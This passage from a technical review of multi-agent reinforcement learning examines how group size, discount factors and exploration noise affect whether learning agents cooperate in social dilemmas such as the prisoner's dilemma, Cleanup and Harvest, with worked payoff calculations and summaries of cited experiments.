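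This may be why all of Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs in Cleanup ended up with a cleaner, while the selfish groups of five and seven in other studies did not. Those studies also used different algorithms and versions of the game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In experiments with people, the effect of group size on cooperation depends on how the benefit of cooperating changes. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports that larger groups cooperated less when the cost and benefit of cooperating stayed the same, but more when the benefit rose in proportion to the number of players. In the follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), the benefit rose with the number of cooperators up to a point and then stayed level, and the effect of group size was curvilinear.

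These were one-shot decisions, and people may care about the group's gain, which a selfish learner's update does not include. With the benefit per head fixed at 0.6, the learner's single-round gradient is −0.4 regardless of group size.

### Noise, drift and retaliation

Even when the benefit per head is fixed, a larger group makes it harder for an agent to learn from its rewards how contributing affects them. Suppose each of the others contributes half the time, independently. Their choices then add noise to the agent's reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 × (m/N) × √(N − 1). At m/N = 0.6, this is 0.6 in a group of five and 3 in a group of 101, while the agent loses 0.4 by contributing in either group. It needs about 25 times as many samples in the larger group to estimate that loss equally well.

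In a single round, this noise slows an agent in learning that defecting earns more reward, so it doesn't favour defection. It does more harm when an agent has to detect a benefit from cooperating. If all agents receive the group's total and m = 3, one contribution raises the reward by 2, but the other agents add noise of 2 in a group of five and 10 in a group of 101. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that Cleanup agents did better when they shared rewards partially than when they shared them fully.

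With a fixed multiplier, the result reverses. At m = 3, increasing the group from five agents to 101 reduces the noise from the other agents from 0.6 to about 0.15 and raises the payoff an agent loses by contributing from 0.4 to 0.97, so defection becomes both more profitable and easier to learn.

An agent's Q-values also go out of date faster as more agents learn, as Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) note in *Learning through probing*. With m/N = 0.6, if the others all reduce their contribution rate from 0.5 to 0.4, an agent's reward falls by 0.24 in a group of five and by 6 in a group of 101. An agent that hasn't tried one of its two moves since the change will overrate that move by the same amount. In the larger group, this error is 15 times the true difference between the moves.

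The error can favour either move, depending on which one the agent has neglected. It is smaller if the other agents change in different directions, because their changes partly cancel out.

Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent in a larger group, because an agent that stops contributing to a public good hurts every other agent, whereas in a pair it hurts only its partner. Suppose five agents all contribute with m = 3, and then one stops, which gains it 0.4. If another agent stops in response, the defector loses 0.6, but so does each of the three agents still contributing. If those three stop too, one defection can end cooperation throughout the group.

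One retaliator is enough to cancel the defector's gain in this group of five. At the same multiplier, it takes three in a group of ten and 33 in a group of 100, because each withdrawal reduces the defector's payoff by less. If the benefit per head stays at 0.6, one retaliator is enough at any group size, but in a group of 100 its withdrawal also hurts 98 bystanders. A penalty aimed at one agent, like the time-out beam in Harvest, avoids hurting bystanders.

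*Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) makes the related point that group interactions "blur the trails of those who defect". But in its evolutionary model on a lattice, large groups can tolerate a few defectors, so cooperators and defectors coexist under a wider range of conditions as groups grow. The paper also cites experiments in which groups of 40 or 100 provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10.

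### Changing how many agents want the same thing

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) kept the number of agents at 24 and varied how many of them wanted the same outcome. Each agent trained its own network on its own experience. In the game, Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat berries of several colours and can replant unripe ones in a different colour. Berries of a given colour ripen faster when there are more of them, so everyone benefits if one colour dominates. By default, an agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Replanting takes time the agent could spend eating.

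When the agents were divided evenly into four groups with different favourite colours, they worked against one another and returns were low. As the largest group grew, planting of the most common colour stayed very low until the group reached a threshold size, then rose sharply. A large group with the same taste appeared to be necessary for high returns but did not guarantee them. In a longer run, a group of 11 was enough for high returns against groups of 5, 4 and 4, because two of the smaller groups eventually began planting the largest group's colour.

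More agreement therefore helped the agents get started but did not stop them from free-riding. Even when all 24 had the same favourite, they stopped increasing its share once it made up about 58% of the berries. When the game started with only one colour, they kept it that way and reached the highest returns. Köster and colleagues conclude that, beyond 58%, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. The delay between planting and eating may also have kept them from going further, since a group that starts with a single colour doesn't need to learn the value of planting.

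### Large populations that play in pairs

Population size has different effects when agents play in pairs. Adding agents doesn't dilute the benefit of cooperating, and an agent that retaliates hurts only its current partner. But each agent may get less training in a larger population. If an experimenter runs 10,000 matches in total, two agents play 10,000 each, whereas 100 agents play only 200 each.

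The number of agents hardly matters in some populations. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed deep Q-learning agents on a square grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and receives the average payoff. They compared grids of 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents with payoffs of R = 1, S = −0.25, T = 1.25 and P = 0. Cooperation fell along nearly the same curve in all three as exploration increased, though agents on the larger grids cooperated slightly less when exploration was low.

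Which agents played each other mattered more. With 900 agents and an average of four neighbours each, three kinds of network, including the grid and a random network, gave almost identical results. Agents on a small-world network, which adds long-range links, cooperated little at any level of exploration.

All of Weng and Lee's agents shared one network and one replay buffer, so these results don't come from independent learners. A larger population also adds experiences to the shared buffer faster. If the buffer held 90,000 experiences in every grid, as the unchanged settings imply, it covered the last 100 steps for 900 agents but only the last 36 for 2,500.

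### When a population does better than a pair

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that changing partners can reverse the usual result. They simulated 1,000 selfish gradient learners, divided into subgroups of equal size, and at each step paired the agents at random within each subgroup. Each pair played a repeated game averaging 10,000 rounds, and then both agents took one small gradient step. Agents in subgroups of two always had the same partner, while any two agents in a single group of 1,000 met about once in 999 steps.

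This design kept the total population, the payoffs and the number of updates per agent constant. Each agent's strategy consisted of an opening move and a response to each possible outcome of the previous round. The starting probabilities were random and often close to 0 or 1, so the population included many different strategies.

With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the fixed pairs ended with an average payoff just above 1. A few pairs learned to cooperate, but most defected. When all 1,000 agents could meet, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The result was similar with uniformly random starting strategies, and with agents that tried small random changes instead of computing a gradient.

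The gradients for reactive strategies help explain the recovery. As before, p and q are an agent's probabilities of cooperating after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects.

1. Most agents begin by learning to defect, because most partners aren't reciprocal enough to reward cooperation.
2. Some agents remain close to tit-for-tat. An always-defect partner doesn't reduce their p, because it never cooperates.
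3. Other agents sometimes meet these reciprocators, and their updates then point toward cooperation. In the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, take an agent with p = 0.8 and q = 0. Its gradient on q is +2.5 against tit-for-tat and −0.5 against always defect.
4. As more agents reciprocate, more encounters reward cooperation, and even the outright defectors begin to change.

A fixed pair can recover only if one of its two members remains reciprocal enough, whereas a few such agents in a mixed population can influence everyone. McAvoy and colleagues stress that this effect depends on the variety of starting strategies. If all the agents started as unconditional defectors, switching partners would never make them cooperate.

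Larger subgroups didn't always need more time. As the population grows without limit, the number of updates each agent needs stays finite. But subgroups only slightly larger than two could still fail, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple size threshold.

They also tested a prisoner's dilemma with S = −1, T = 9, R = 3 and P = 0, in which two players do best by taking turns exploiting each other. This earns each player an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so the game doesn't meet the definition of a social dilemma used earlier. Fixed pairs mostly defected. Larger subgroups learned to cooperate, and still larger ones learned to take turns.

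Changing partners did not help in every game. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Fixed pairs quickly came close to the best average payoff by settling on an outcome that favoured one of them. Randomly matched agents struggled to do this, because roles that suit one partner may not suit the next.

### Why a large population is not enough

Wolfe and Plotkin's population of 2,500 equally fast gradient learners ended in defection, despite its size. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that their agents respond to the whole population at once, whereas McAvoy and colleagues' agents update after meeting each partner. This could matter for an agent whose q is already at its minimum. Meeting a defector cannot lower q any further, but meeting a reciprocator raises it. If the agent averages over all partners before updating, the defectors can cancel out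 the reciprocators' effect.

Wolfe and Plotkin compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and found that a larger population mainly made the outcome more predictable. Repeated runs with ten agents often ended differently under the same settings. With 1,000 agents, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined whether the population cooperated or defected. A small population may by chance start with unusually many or few reciprocators, while a large one starts close to the average.

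Random matching has not produced the same benefit in deep reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten PPO agents on the donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. The agents converged to defection, although a reciprocity of only 0.2 would have made cooperation worthwhile.

Song and colleagues changed the pairs at every step of a 50-step episode, so an agent met any given partner at most five or six times per episode on average, whereas McAvoy and colleagues kept each pair together for thousands of rounds, which gave each agent time to reward or punish its partner. New neural networks also tend to start with similar, weakly reciprocal policies, so Song and colleagues' population may have lacked the variety needed for a recovery. They did not vary the population size, so their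 result cannot show whether ten agents were too few.

Anastassacos and Musolesi varied the number of agents by adding agents with fixed strategies. Two deep Q-learners playing only each other learned to defect every time. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tit-for-tat agents one by one and matched all the agents at random for games of 20 rounds. The learners earned much more with one tit-for-tat agent present, and they consistently cooperated with each other once there were two.

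Each learner made 500 updates, one after each match. With two tit-for-tat agents present, about 167 of those matches were against the other learner, and the rest were against tit-for-tat, which reliably punished defection. The experiment therefore changed both the number of agents and the kind of opponent the learners faced. Adding a strategy called Sneaky, which defects after its opponent cooperates three times in a row, led one learner to mainly defect and left the other with almost no reward.

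### What each comparison held fixed

| Comparison | Payoffs | Training | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues: larger group with one taste, 24 agents in total | Same rules | Same number of steps | How many agents disagreed |
| Weng and Lee: 900 to 2,500 agents | Same, with four neighbours each | Same number of steps | How far back the shared buffer reached |
| McAvoy and colleagues: subgroups of 2 to 1,000 | Same | Same number of updates per agent | How often the same two agents met |
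| Wolfe and Plotkin: 10 to 1,000 agents | Same, averaged over all partners | One update per agent per step | How closely the starting mix matched the average |
| Anastassacos and Musolesi: 2 to 4 agents | Same | 500 updates per learner | The share of matches against fixed strategies |

McAvoy and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of possible partners can itself change the outcome. Their agents cooperated more when they had more possible partners, even though they played far less with each one, so less training per pair does not necessarily lead to defection. However, these agents used simple strategies with varied starting points, and deep learners may behave differently.

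The evidence on larger groups sharing one resource is weaker. By the arithmetic, a smaller benefit per head is enough to make selfish learners defect, and Willis and colleagues' Harvest result does not rule out that explanation. None of these experiments increases the number of players in a single public-goods game while holding both m/N and the number of updates per agent constant, so the effects of noise, drift and weaker retaliation on deep learners remain predictions from the arithmetic.

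## How much the future counts

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting is immediate and the partner's retaliation comes later. Retaliation can therefore deter defection only if the discount factor γ is high enough. A high γ makes stable cooperation possible, but it doesn't lead learners to cooperate, and in some games it gives them more reason to defect.

### Thresholds for stable cooperation

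Suppose two players use grim trigger and have cooperated so far. A player that keeps cooperating earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ) in total. A player that defects earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Under Pavlov, a defector earns T, then P for one round, and then R again. Only two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so cooperating is better when

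R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the reference game, the thresholds are 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for Pavlov. Pavlov's is higher because its punishment lasts only one round. Usui and Ueda, who derive both conditions, add that Pavlov requires T + P < 2R. Otherwise the gain from one defection is at least as large as the loss from one round of punishment, and no γ below 1 is enough. This requirement rules out Pavlov in two of the experiments described earlier.

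| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Reference game (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Foerster and colleagues (0, −1, −2, −3) | 1/2 | Never stable |
| Piche and colleagues (5, 3, 1, 0) | 1/2 | Never stable |

Slower punishment also raises the threshold. One of the equilibria in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* is a grim trigger that reacts one round late. A defector can then earn T twice before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes γ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the reference game, this raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.58.

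A learner facing a fixed tit-for-tat partner can cooperate constantly, defect constantly or alternate between the two. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates the returns for the payoffs in the table's last row. At γ = 0.6, constant cooperation yields 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. Cooperation becomes the best reply to tit-for-tat only at γ = 2/3, compared with 1/2 against a grim-trigger partner. In the reference game, both thresholds are 1/3.

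Discounting also raises the reciprocity threshold in the donation game. Because the partner responds a round later, an extra cooperation returns γbr instead of br, so it benefits the learner only if γr exceeds c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the partner's reciprocity r must exceed 0.56 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, even perfect tit-for-tat gives the learner no net gain from cooperating.

### Stable does not mean learned

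Raising γ adds cooperative equilibria, but always defecting remains an equilibrium, and learners that start near random play still tend to reach it. Foerster and colleagues used γ = 0.96, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, and their naive learners still defected. Bertrand and colleagues show that a Q-learner can move from constant defection to Pavlov at γ = 0.6, but only if its initial Q-values are suitably optimistic.

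Raising the discount factor γ doesn't make a new Q-learner favor cooperation while its partner still moves at random. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises the Q-value of defection from 25 to 250 and that of cooperation from 24 to 249, so defection still leads by 1.

Garrido-Merchán argues that an experiment in which learners defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6 would have measured the threshold of 1/2, not a property of the learning algorithm. But naive learners often fail to find a cooperative equilibrium when one exists, so cooperation above the threshold is still evidence about the algorithm. Q-learners can also cooperate below the threshold, because stale estimates can keep them in cooperative cycles that are not equilibria.

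Populations of Q-learners usually cooperate more at higher discount factors (γ). In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), agents on a lattice hardly cooperated at all when γ was 0.7 or lower, whatever the size of their neighbourhoods. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports that, with learning rates and discount factors each varied from 0.1 to 0.9, small learning rates and large discount factors generally favoured cooperation. Zheng and colleagues describe another experiment in which raising γ enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated, while the size of the temptation to defect had little influence.

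The relationship isn't always this simple. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) found steadily rising cooperation when the game's multiplier was 2.05 or 2.66, but not in an interval between those values. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), where agents also respond to reputation, cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating at γ = 0.9 than at 0.6 or 1. The paper attributes this to a very large γ weakening the influence of reputation on the learning signal. The drop at γ = 1 may also occur partly because Q-values don't converge to a finite value in an endless game with positive payoffs.

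How often agents meet the same partner also matters. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) paired learners with random neighbours on a network. An agent with more neighbours can expect shorter runs against opponents with the same strategy, which the paper compares to having a lower discount factor.

Language models can respond to a discount factor without being trained on the game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested them in an endless donation game at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most cooperated more when γ was higher, especially the reasoning models. These models considered γ when reasoning about each move, whereas γ affects a trained learner only through its updates.

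### What the discount factor does in a deep learner

One round of a matrix game is one step of learning, but in a gridworld an agent may need dozens of steps to cooperate or retaliate, and each step multiplies later rewards by γ again. The table shows how quickly those rewards lose weight. The last column gives the standard deviation of the discounted return, as a multiple of the standard deviation of a single reward, when rewards vary independently from step to step.

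| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Noise in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | Almost 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 22.4 |

A discount factor that looks high in a matrix game can therefore be low in a gridworld. If each round of the reference game took k steps, the discount factor per round would be γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, grim trigger would remain stable for rounds of up to 109 steps and Pavlov for rounds of up to 68. At γ = 0.9, the limits would be 10 and 6 steps.

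The same effect appears when a single agent is alone with the two-by-two block of apples in Harvest. Under Hughes and colleagues' regrowth rates, an agent that repeatedly takes one apple and waits for it to regrow can expect a discounted return of about 5.9 at γ = 0.99, compared with 3.9 for eating all four in a row. At γ = 0.9, waiting yields only 1.5 and eating all four yields 3.4, so an impatient agent would destroy its own supply.

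Patience cannot, however, make up for a benefit that goes to others. In the earlier Cleanup example, an agent misses one apple while cleaning, and three more grow over the next hundred steps. If it receives the group's total reward, those three apples are worth 1.88 to it at γ = 0.99 and 0.27 at γ = 0.9, so it should clean only at the higher value. If it receives only its own fifth of them, they are worth 0.38 at γ = 0.99 and 0.6 without discounting, which is still less than the apple it missed, so a selfish agent would not clean at any γ.

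A longer horizon also makes learning harder. The return includes more of the random variation in later rewards, much of it caused by the other agents, while the effect of a single action may be no larger than before. Q-learning uses its estimate for the next state instead of summing whole sequences of rewards, but errors in that estimate accumulate. If every target is too high by 0.1, the estimates end up too high by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99. Such errors can change the agent's choice only if they differ between actions.

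Episode length also limits how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the end has little effect on most decisions. In a ten-round matrix game, the same γ gives a horizon far beyond the last round, so episode length matters more than discounting. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* simulated users of a shared resource who took the remaining time into account. A higher discount factor slowed overuse and sometimes reversed it, but cooperation declined as the end approached, and the resource eventually collapsed. A deep learner can show the same pattern only if its observations or memory indicate how much time is left.

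### When patience leads to aggression

In the 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues, agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. The thresholds above concern a game in which a higher discount factor favors cooperation, because the reward for cooperating comes later. In Gathering, the reward for attacking comes later, and Leibo and colleagues think this probably explains the result there.

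The earlier example of a scarce map with a removal time of 25 steps shows how much discounting can matter. Without discounting, an attacker there loses 1.3 apples and gains 3.1.

| γ | Discounted cost of aiming | Discounted gain from the rival's absence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.5 | +1.3 |

With these numbers, attacking becomes worthwhile at a γ of about 0.945. Agents with a lower γ don't attack because the benefit comes too late to count for much. A higher discount factor generally favours the behaviour with the delayed payoff, which is cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and restraint in Harvest, but aggression in Gathering. When an agent's move has no effect on its later rewards, as in the games without memory that Russell and colleagues analysed, γ does not affect its incentives.

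Wolfpack fits this rule less well. A wolf that waits for its partner delays its reward, so patience should favour hunting together. But the more patient wolves hunted alone more often, and Leibo and colleagues don't explain why. Noisier value estimates at a high γ might have made coordination harder to learn, but the experiment did not separate the agents' patience from how well they learned.

### Shared resources that can collapse

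In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, valuing future rewards supports cooperation only because the partner responds to the agent's actions. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, examined a game in which the environment responds instead. Defection makes a shared environment more likely to collapse, which hurts everyone.

Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, reproduces the result with two agents and one step per year. While the environment is prosperous, each agent can contribute 5 to a public good. The game multiplies each contribution by 1.2 and splits it equally, so contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If both defect, the environment has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and if only one defects, a 1% chance. After a collapse, both agents receive a fixed negative payoff each year whatever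 they do, and the chance of recovery is only 0.01% per year. The agents can observe the state of the environment but not each other's past moves, so neither can reciprocate.

Using Barfuss's formulas with a collapse payoff of −5 per year gives three ranges:

- **Tragedy, γ below about 0.970:** defecting is better whatever the other agent does.
- **Coordination, γ between about 0.970 and 0.995:** cooperating is better if the other agent cooperates, and defecting is better if it defects.
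- **Comedy, γ above about 0.995:** cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

The two boundaries correspond to horizons of roughly 33 and 190 years. In the highest range, patience makes cooperation stable and also removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, which no discount factor can do in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The collapse also has to be severe enough to make cooperation worthwhile. An agent that cooperates alone delays the expected collapse from 50 years to 100. It gives up 2 per year for those 100 years, or 200 in total, to avoid 50 years of collapse. Even an agent that doesn't discount would therefore cooperate alone only if collapse reduced its payoff by more than about 4 per year. Barfuss and colleagues also found conditions under which even strong concern for the future did not turn the tragedy into a comedy. For large groups, they found that the severity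 required per agent approached a fixed value that did not depend on the public good's multiplier.

These ranges describe incentives, which learners may still fail to discover. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) notes that the original study also used an actor-critic learning dynamic, similar to the replicator equations of evolutionary game theory. An agent learning from its own experience would face a harder problem in Barfuss's example. If both agents moved at random, the environment would last about 100 steps before collapsing and then take about 10,000 to recover, so only about 1% of their experience would come from the state in which cooperation makes a difference.

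## Exploration noise and the cost it puts on cooperation

In a repeated game, an agent that explores by making random moves sometimes defects by accident, which can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise cooperate. Exploration also makes the agent's responses to its partner less reliable, which weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate.

### What mistakes do to repeated-game strategies

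Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with probability e in every round. Each then cooperates with probability p = 1 − e after its partner cooperates and q = e after its partner defects, so reciprocity is r = 1 − 2e. Wolfe and Plotkin's relation x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁ gives the long-run rate of cooperation for two identical players:

x = q / (1 − r) = e / 2e = 1/2

At any error rate above zero, the players cooperate only half the time in the long run. After one accidental defection, they take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection, which also lasts until the next mistake. A lower error rate only makes these changes less frequent. At least one player makes a mistake about every 10 rounds at an error rate of 5%, and about every 100 rounds at 0.5%.

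The table compares five strategies, each played against itself. The forgiving player aims to cooperate after half of its partner's defections. The payoffs are for the reference game, where error-free cooperation earns 3 per round.

| Strategy | Cooperation at 5% error | Cooperation at 0.5% error | Average payoff at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 91% | 99% | 2.82 |
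| Pavlov | 86% | 99% | 2.73 |
| Grim trigger | 7% | 0.7% | 1.15 |
| Always defect | 5% | 0.5% | 1.10 |

Pavlov players cooperate again two rounds after a single mistake. Grim-trigger players return to cooperation only if both make a mistake in the same round. At a 5% error rate, this happens on average once in 400 rounds. Grim trigger is an equilibrium that can support permanent cooperation, but with errors it does little better than always defecting.

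*On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) simulates pairs of Q-learners with constant exploration and one round of memory. It counts their strategies as cooperative only if they restore cooperation after mutual defection, which grim trigger does not do, and prevent either player from being exploited repeatedly.

### The exploration limit on reciprocity

An agent that chooses at random between both moves with probability epsilon (ε) makes the wrong move with probability ε/2. A tit-for-tat partner exploring in this way has a reciprocity of 1 − ε. Cooperating with it pays only if that exceeds the threshold c/b, so

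ε < 1 − c/b.

At c/b = 0.8, the limit is 0.2. Discounting lowers it further, to about 0.11 at γ = 0.9.

Deep Q-learners usually start at ε = 1.0, where they act at random and cannot reciprocate, whatever strategy they prefer. If ε falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.1, as it did in Leibo and colleagues' Gathering experiments, it stays above 0.2 for 89% of training. A partner that is also learning has an incentive to defect throughout that time. By the time exploration is low enough for tit-for-tat to reward cooperation, both agents may have stopped playing anything like it.

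Forgiveness helps two players recover from mistakes, but it also lowers reciprocity. If an agent forgives a share f of defections, its reciprocity is (1 − ε)(1 − f). The most it can forgive without making defection worthwhile leads to a cooperation rate of

1 − (ε/2) / (1 − c/b)

when both players use that strategy. The table applies this to three games without discounting, and adds the limit for Pavlov.

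| c/b | Limit on ε for tit-for-tat | Limit on ε for Pavlov | Cooperation with the most forgiveness possible, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (reference game) | 0.67 | 0.29 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | None | 75% |

At c/b = 0.8, an agent with ε = 0.1 can forgive only one defection in nine. Pavlov cannot deter defection in the last two games, even without exploration.

Exploration weakens Pavlov in two ways. Suppose two players in the reference game both cooperated in the last round. Cooperating again costs a player 1 now and raises the probability that their moves match by 1 − ε. A match is worth 2(1 − ε) more than a mismatch in the next round, so cooperating pays when

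2γ(1 − ε)² > 1.

This is a special case of a condition that Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) derived in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. It applies to learners whose value estimates account for their own future exploration. At γ = 0.9, the value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 0.8 without exploration, 0.46 at ε = 0.1 and 0.15 at ε = 0.2. Above about ε = 0.25, defecting has the higher value.

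By the same analysis, grim trigger remains an equilibrium up to an ε of about 0.55, and always defect remains one at every exploration rate. The strategy that can recover from mistakes is therefore the first to stop being an equilibrium as exploration increases.

### Weng and Lee's experiment

Weng and Lee designed their lattice experiment mainly to test the effect of exploration. Its 900 agents shared one deep Q-network, whose only inputs were an agent's own last move and the last moves of its four neighbours. The agents chose their moves by softmax, which gives an action with value Q a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random.

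The temperature fell during 95,000 steps of training. Weng and Lee then stopped all learning and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They ran each condition with 30 random seeds. Their measure of exploration was the average temperature over the first half of the annealing period. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, and greed and fear were set to the same value, between 0.1 and 0.4.

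Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or the incentive to defect increased. With greed and fear at 0.25, it stayed relatively high up to an average temperature of about 0.2 and then dropped sharply. Larger networks and replay buffers increased cooperation when exploration was low, but neither prevented the sharp drop.

The gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting also shrank toward zero. The values remained bounded, so training had not diverged. Weng and Lee conclude that a shared network cannot keep the two behaviours separate when exploration is strong. They reject an explanation based on incentives because cooperation collapsed even with fixed payoffs.

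But exploration changes incentives even when payoffs are fixed, because it makes partners less responsive. In the Pavlov calculation above, the value gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.15 without any neural network, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the network is the cause. The smaller gap alone also can't explain cooperation below 50%, because a softmax agent that values both moves equally cooperates half the time. Agents that cooperated less than that must still have favoured defection.

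Two changes to the agents give more direct evidence about the network:

- **Separate groups:** Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. At high exploration, the groups tolerated somewhat harsher payoffs than at intermediate levels, whereas the fully shared network kept getting worse. But the groups cooperated much less overall. The experiment counted them as having collapsed when cooperation fell below 15%, compared with 55% for the shared network.
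- **Extra inputs:** Adding both the current temperature and a measure of training progress to each agent's observations kept cooperation stable, or even raised it slightly, as exploration increased. The temperature alone helped at low to intermediate exploration but made things worse at high levels. The progress measure alone helped only in a narrow range.

The extra inputs resemble the replay "fingerprint" described earlier. Adding them left the payoffs and the exploration schedule unchanged, so their effect suggests that some of the collapse comes from the network failing to distinguish experience from different stages of training. It is less clear why both inputs were necessary, since the temperature follows a fixed schedule and each input should therefore provide much of the same information.

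Weng and Lee tested every policy at the same low temperature, so the damage from exploration appears to last after the temperature has fallen. They also describe a check in which agents always chose the higher-rated move, but they report using a temperature of 1. In their softmax formula, that makes choices more random than in the main test, so the check doesn't establish what greedy agents would do.

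### When noise in learning helps

Unlike exploration, which changes the moves an agent makes, sampling noise changes the estimates the agent learns from those moves, because each update uses a limited number of payoffs rather than the true average payoff.

Suppose a partner cooperates in 95% of rounds. In the reference game, an agent that cooperates with it receives 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 when it defects, for an average of 2.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. If the agent averages 100 such payoffs before updating, the standard error is about 0.065, and with an unlimited sample it would be zero. Sampling noise can therefore vary without making the partner any less reciprocal.

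Barfuss and Meylahn separated the two by studying pairs of learners that remembered only the previous round. The learners used Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning whose target averages over the agent's possible next moves instead of assuming it will choose the best one. They explored with an epsilon-greedy policy, and the main comparisons used a discount factor of 0.99.

The learners updated on exact average payoffs, so chance affected only their starting values. At most 40–50% of starting points led to Pavlov, and only when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half led to the always-defect strategy.

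Barfuss and Meylahn then made the learners estimate those averages from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. With ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3, more than 80% of 1,000 runs ended with both learners preferring Pavlov. The share of runs in the other two equilibria, always defect and grim trigger, rose at first and then fell. They suggest that random errors dislodge learners from these two equilibria more easily than from Pavlov, so more and more pairs end up in the cooperative equilibrium.

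That 80% is the share of runs that reached Pavlov, not the share of cooperative moves. With an ε of 0.1, players err 5% of the time, and two Pavlov players cooperate in 86% of rounds. Noise in the updates helped the players reach Pavlov, but noise in their actions still reduced cooperation afterward.

Sampling noise depends on exploration, however. With fixed payoffs and deterministic strategies, if neither agent explored, each would get the same payoff every time in a given situation. Some exploration was therefore necessary, but too much made Pavlov unstable. In Barfuss and Meylahn's further tests, few pairs cooperated at ε = 0.3, while very low exploration slowed learning.

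### Epsilon-greedy, softmax and entropy bonuses

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent makes mistakes at the same rate regardless of how much reward they lose. Under softmax, it makes fewer mistakes when one move has a much higher value than the other. The table uses the values calculated earlier for the reference game at γ = 0.9, before exploration changes them.

| Shared strategy and last round | Value gap | Wrong moves, epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 | Wrong moves, softmax at τ = 0.5 |
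|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect, any round | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Grim trigger, C, C | 17 | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Pavlov, C, C | 0.8 | 5% | 17% |

Softmax therefore protects cooperation under grim trigger, where defecting has a much lower value than cooperating, but disrupts it under Pavlov. More mistakes also shrink Pavlov's value gap, which makes further mistakes more likely. Barfuss and Meylahn tested only epsilon-greedy and leave open whether their result holds for softmax. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies softmax learners and describes cooperation that can be temporary, so researchers who run a short experiment could mistake it for the final outcome.

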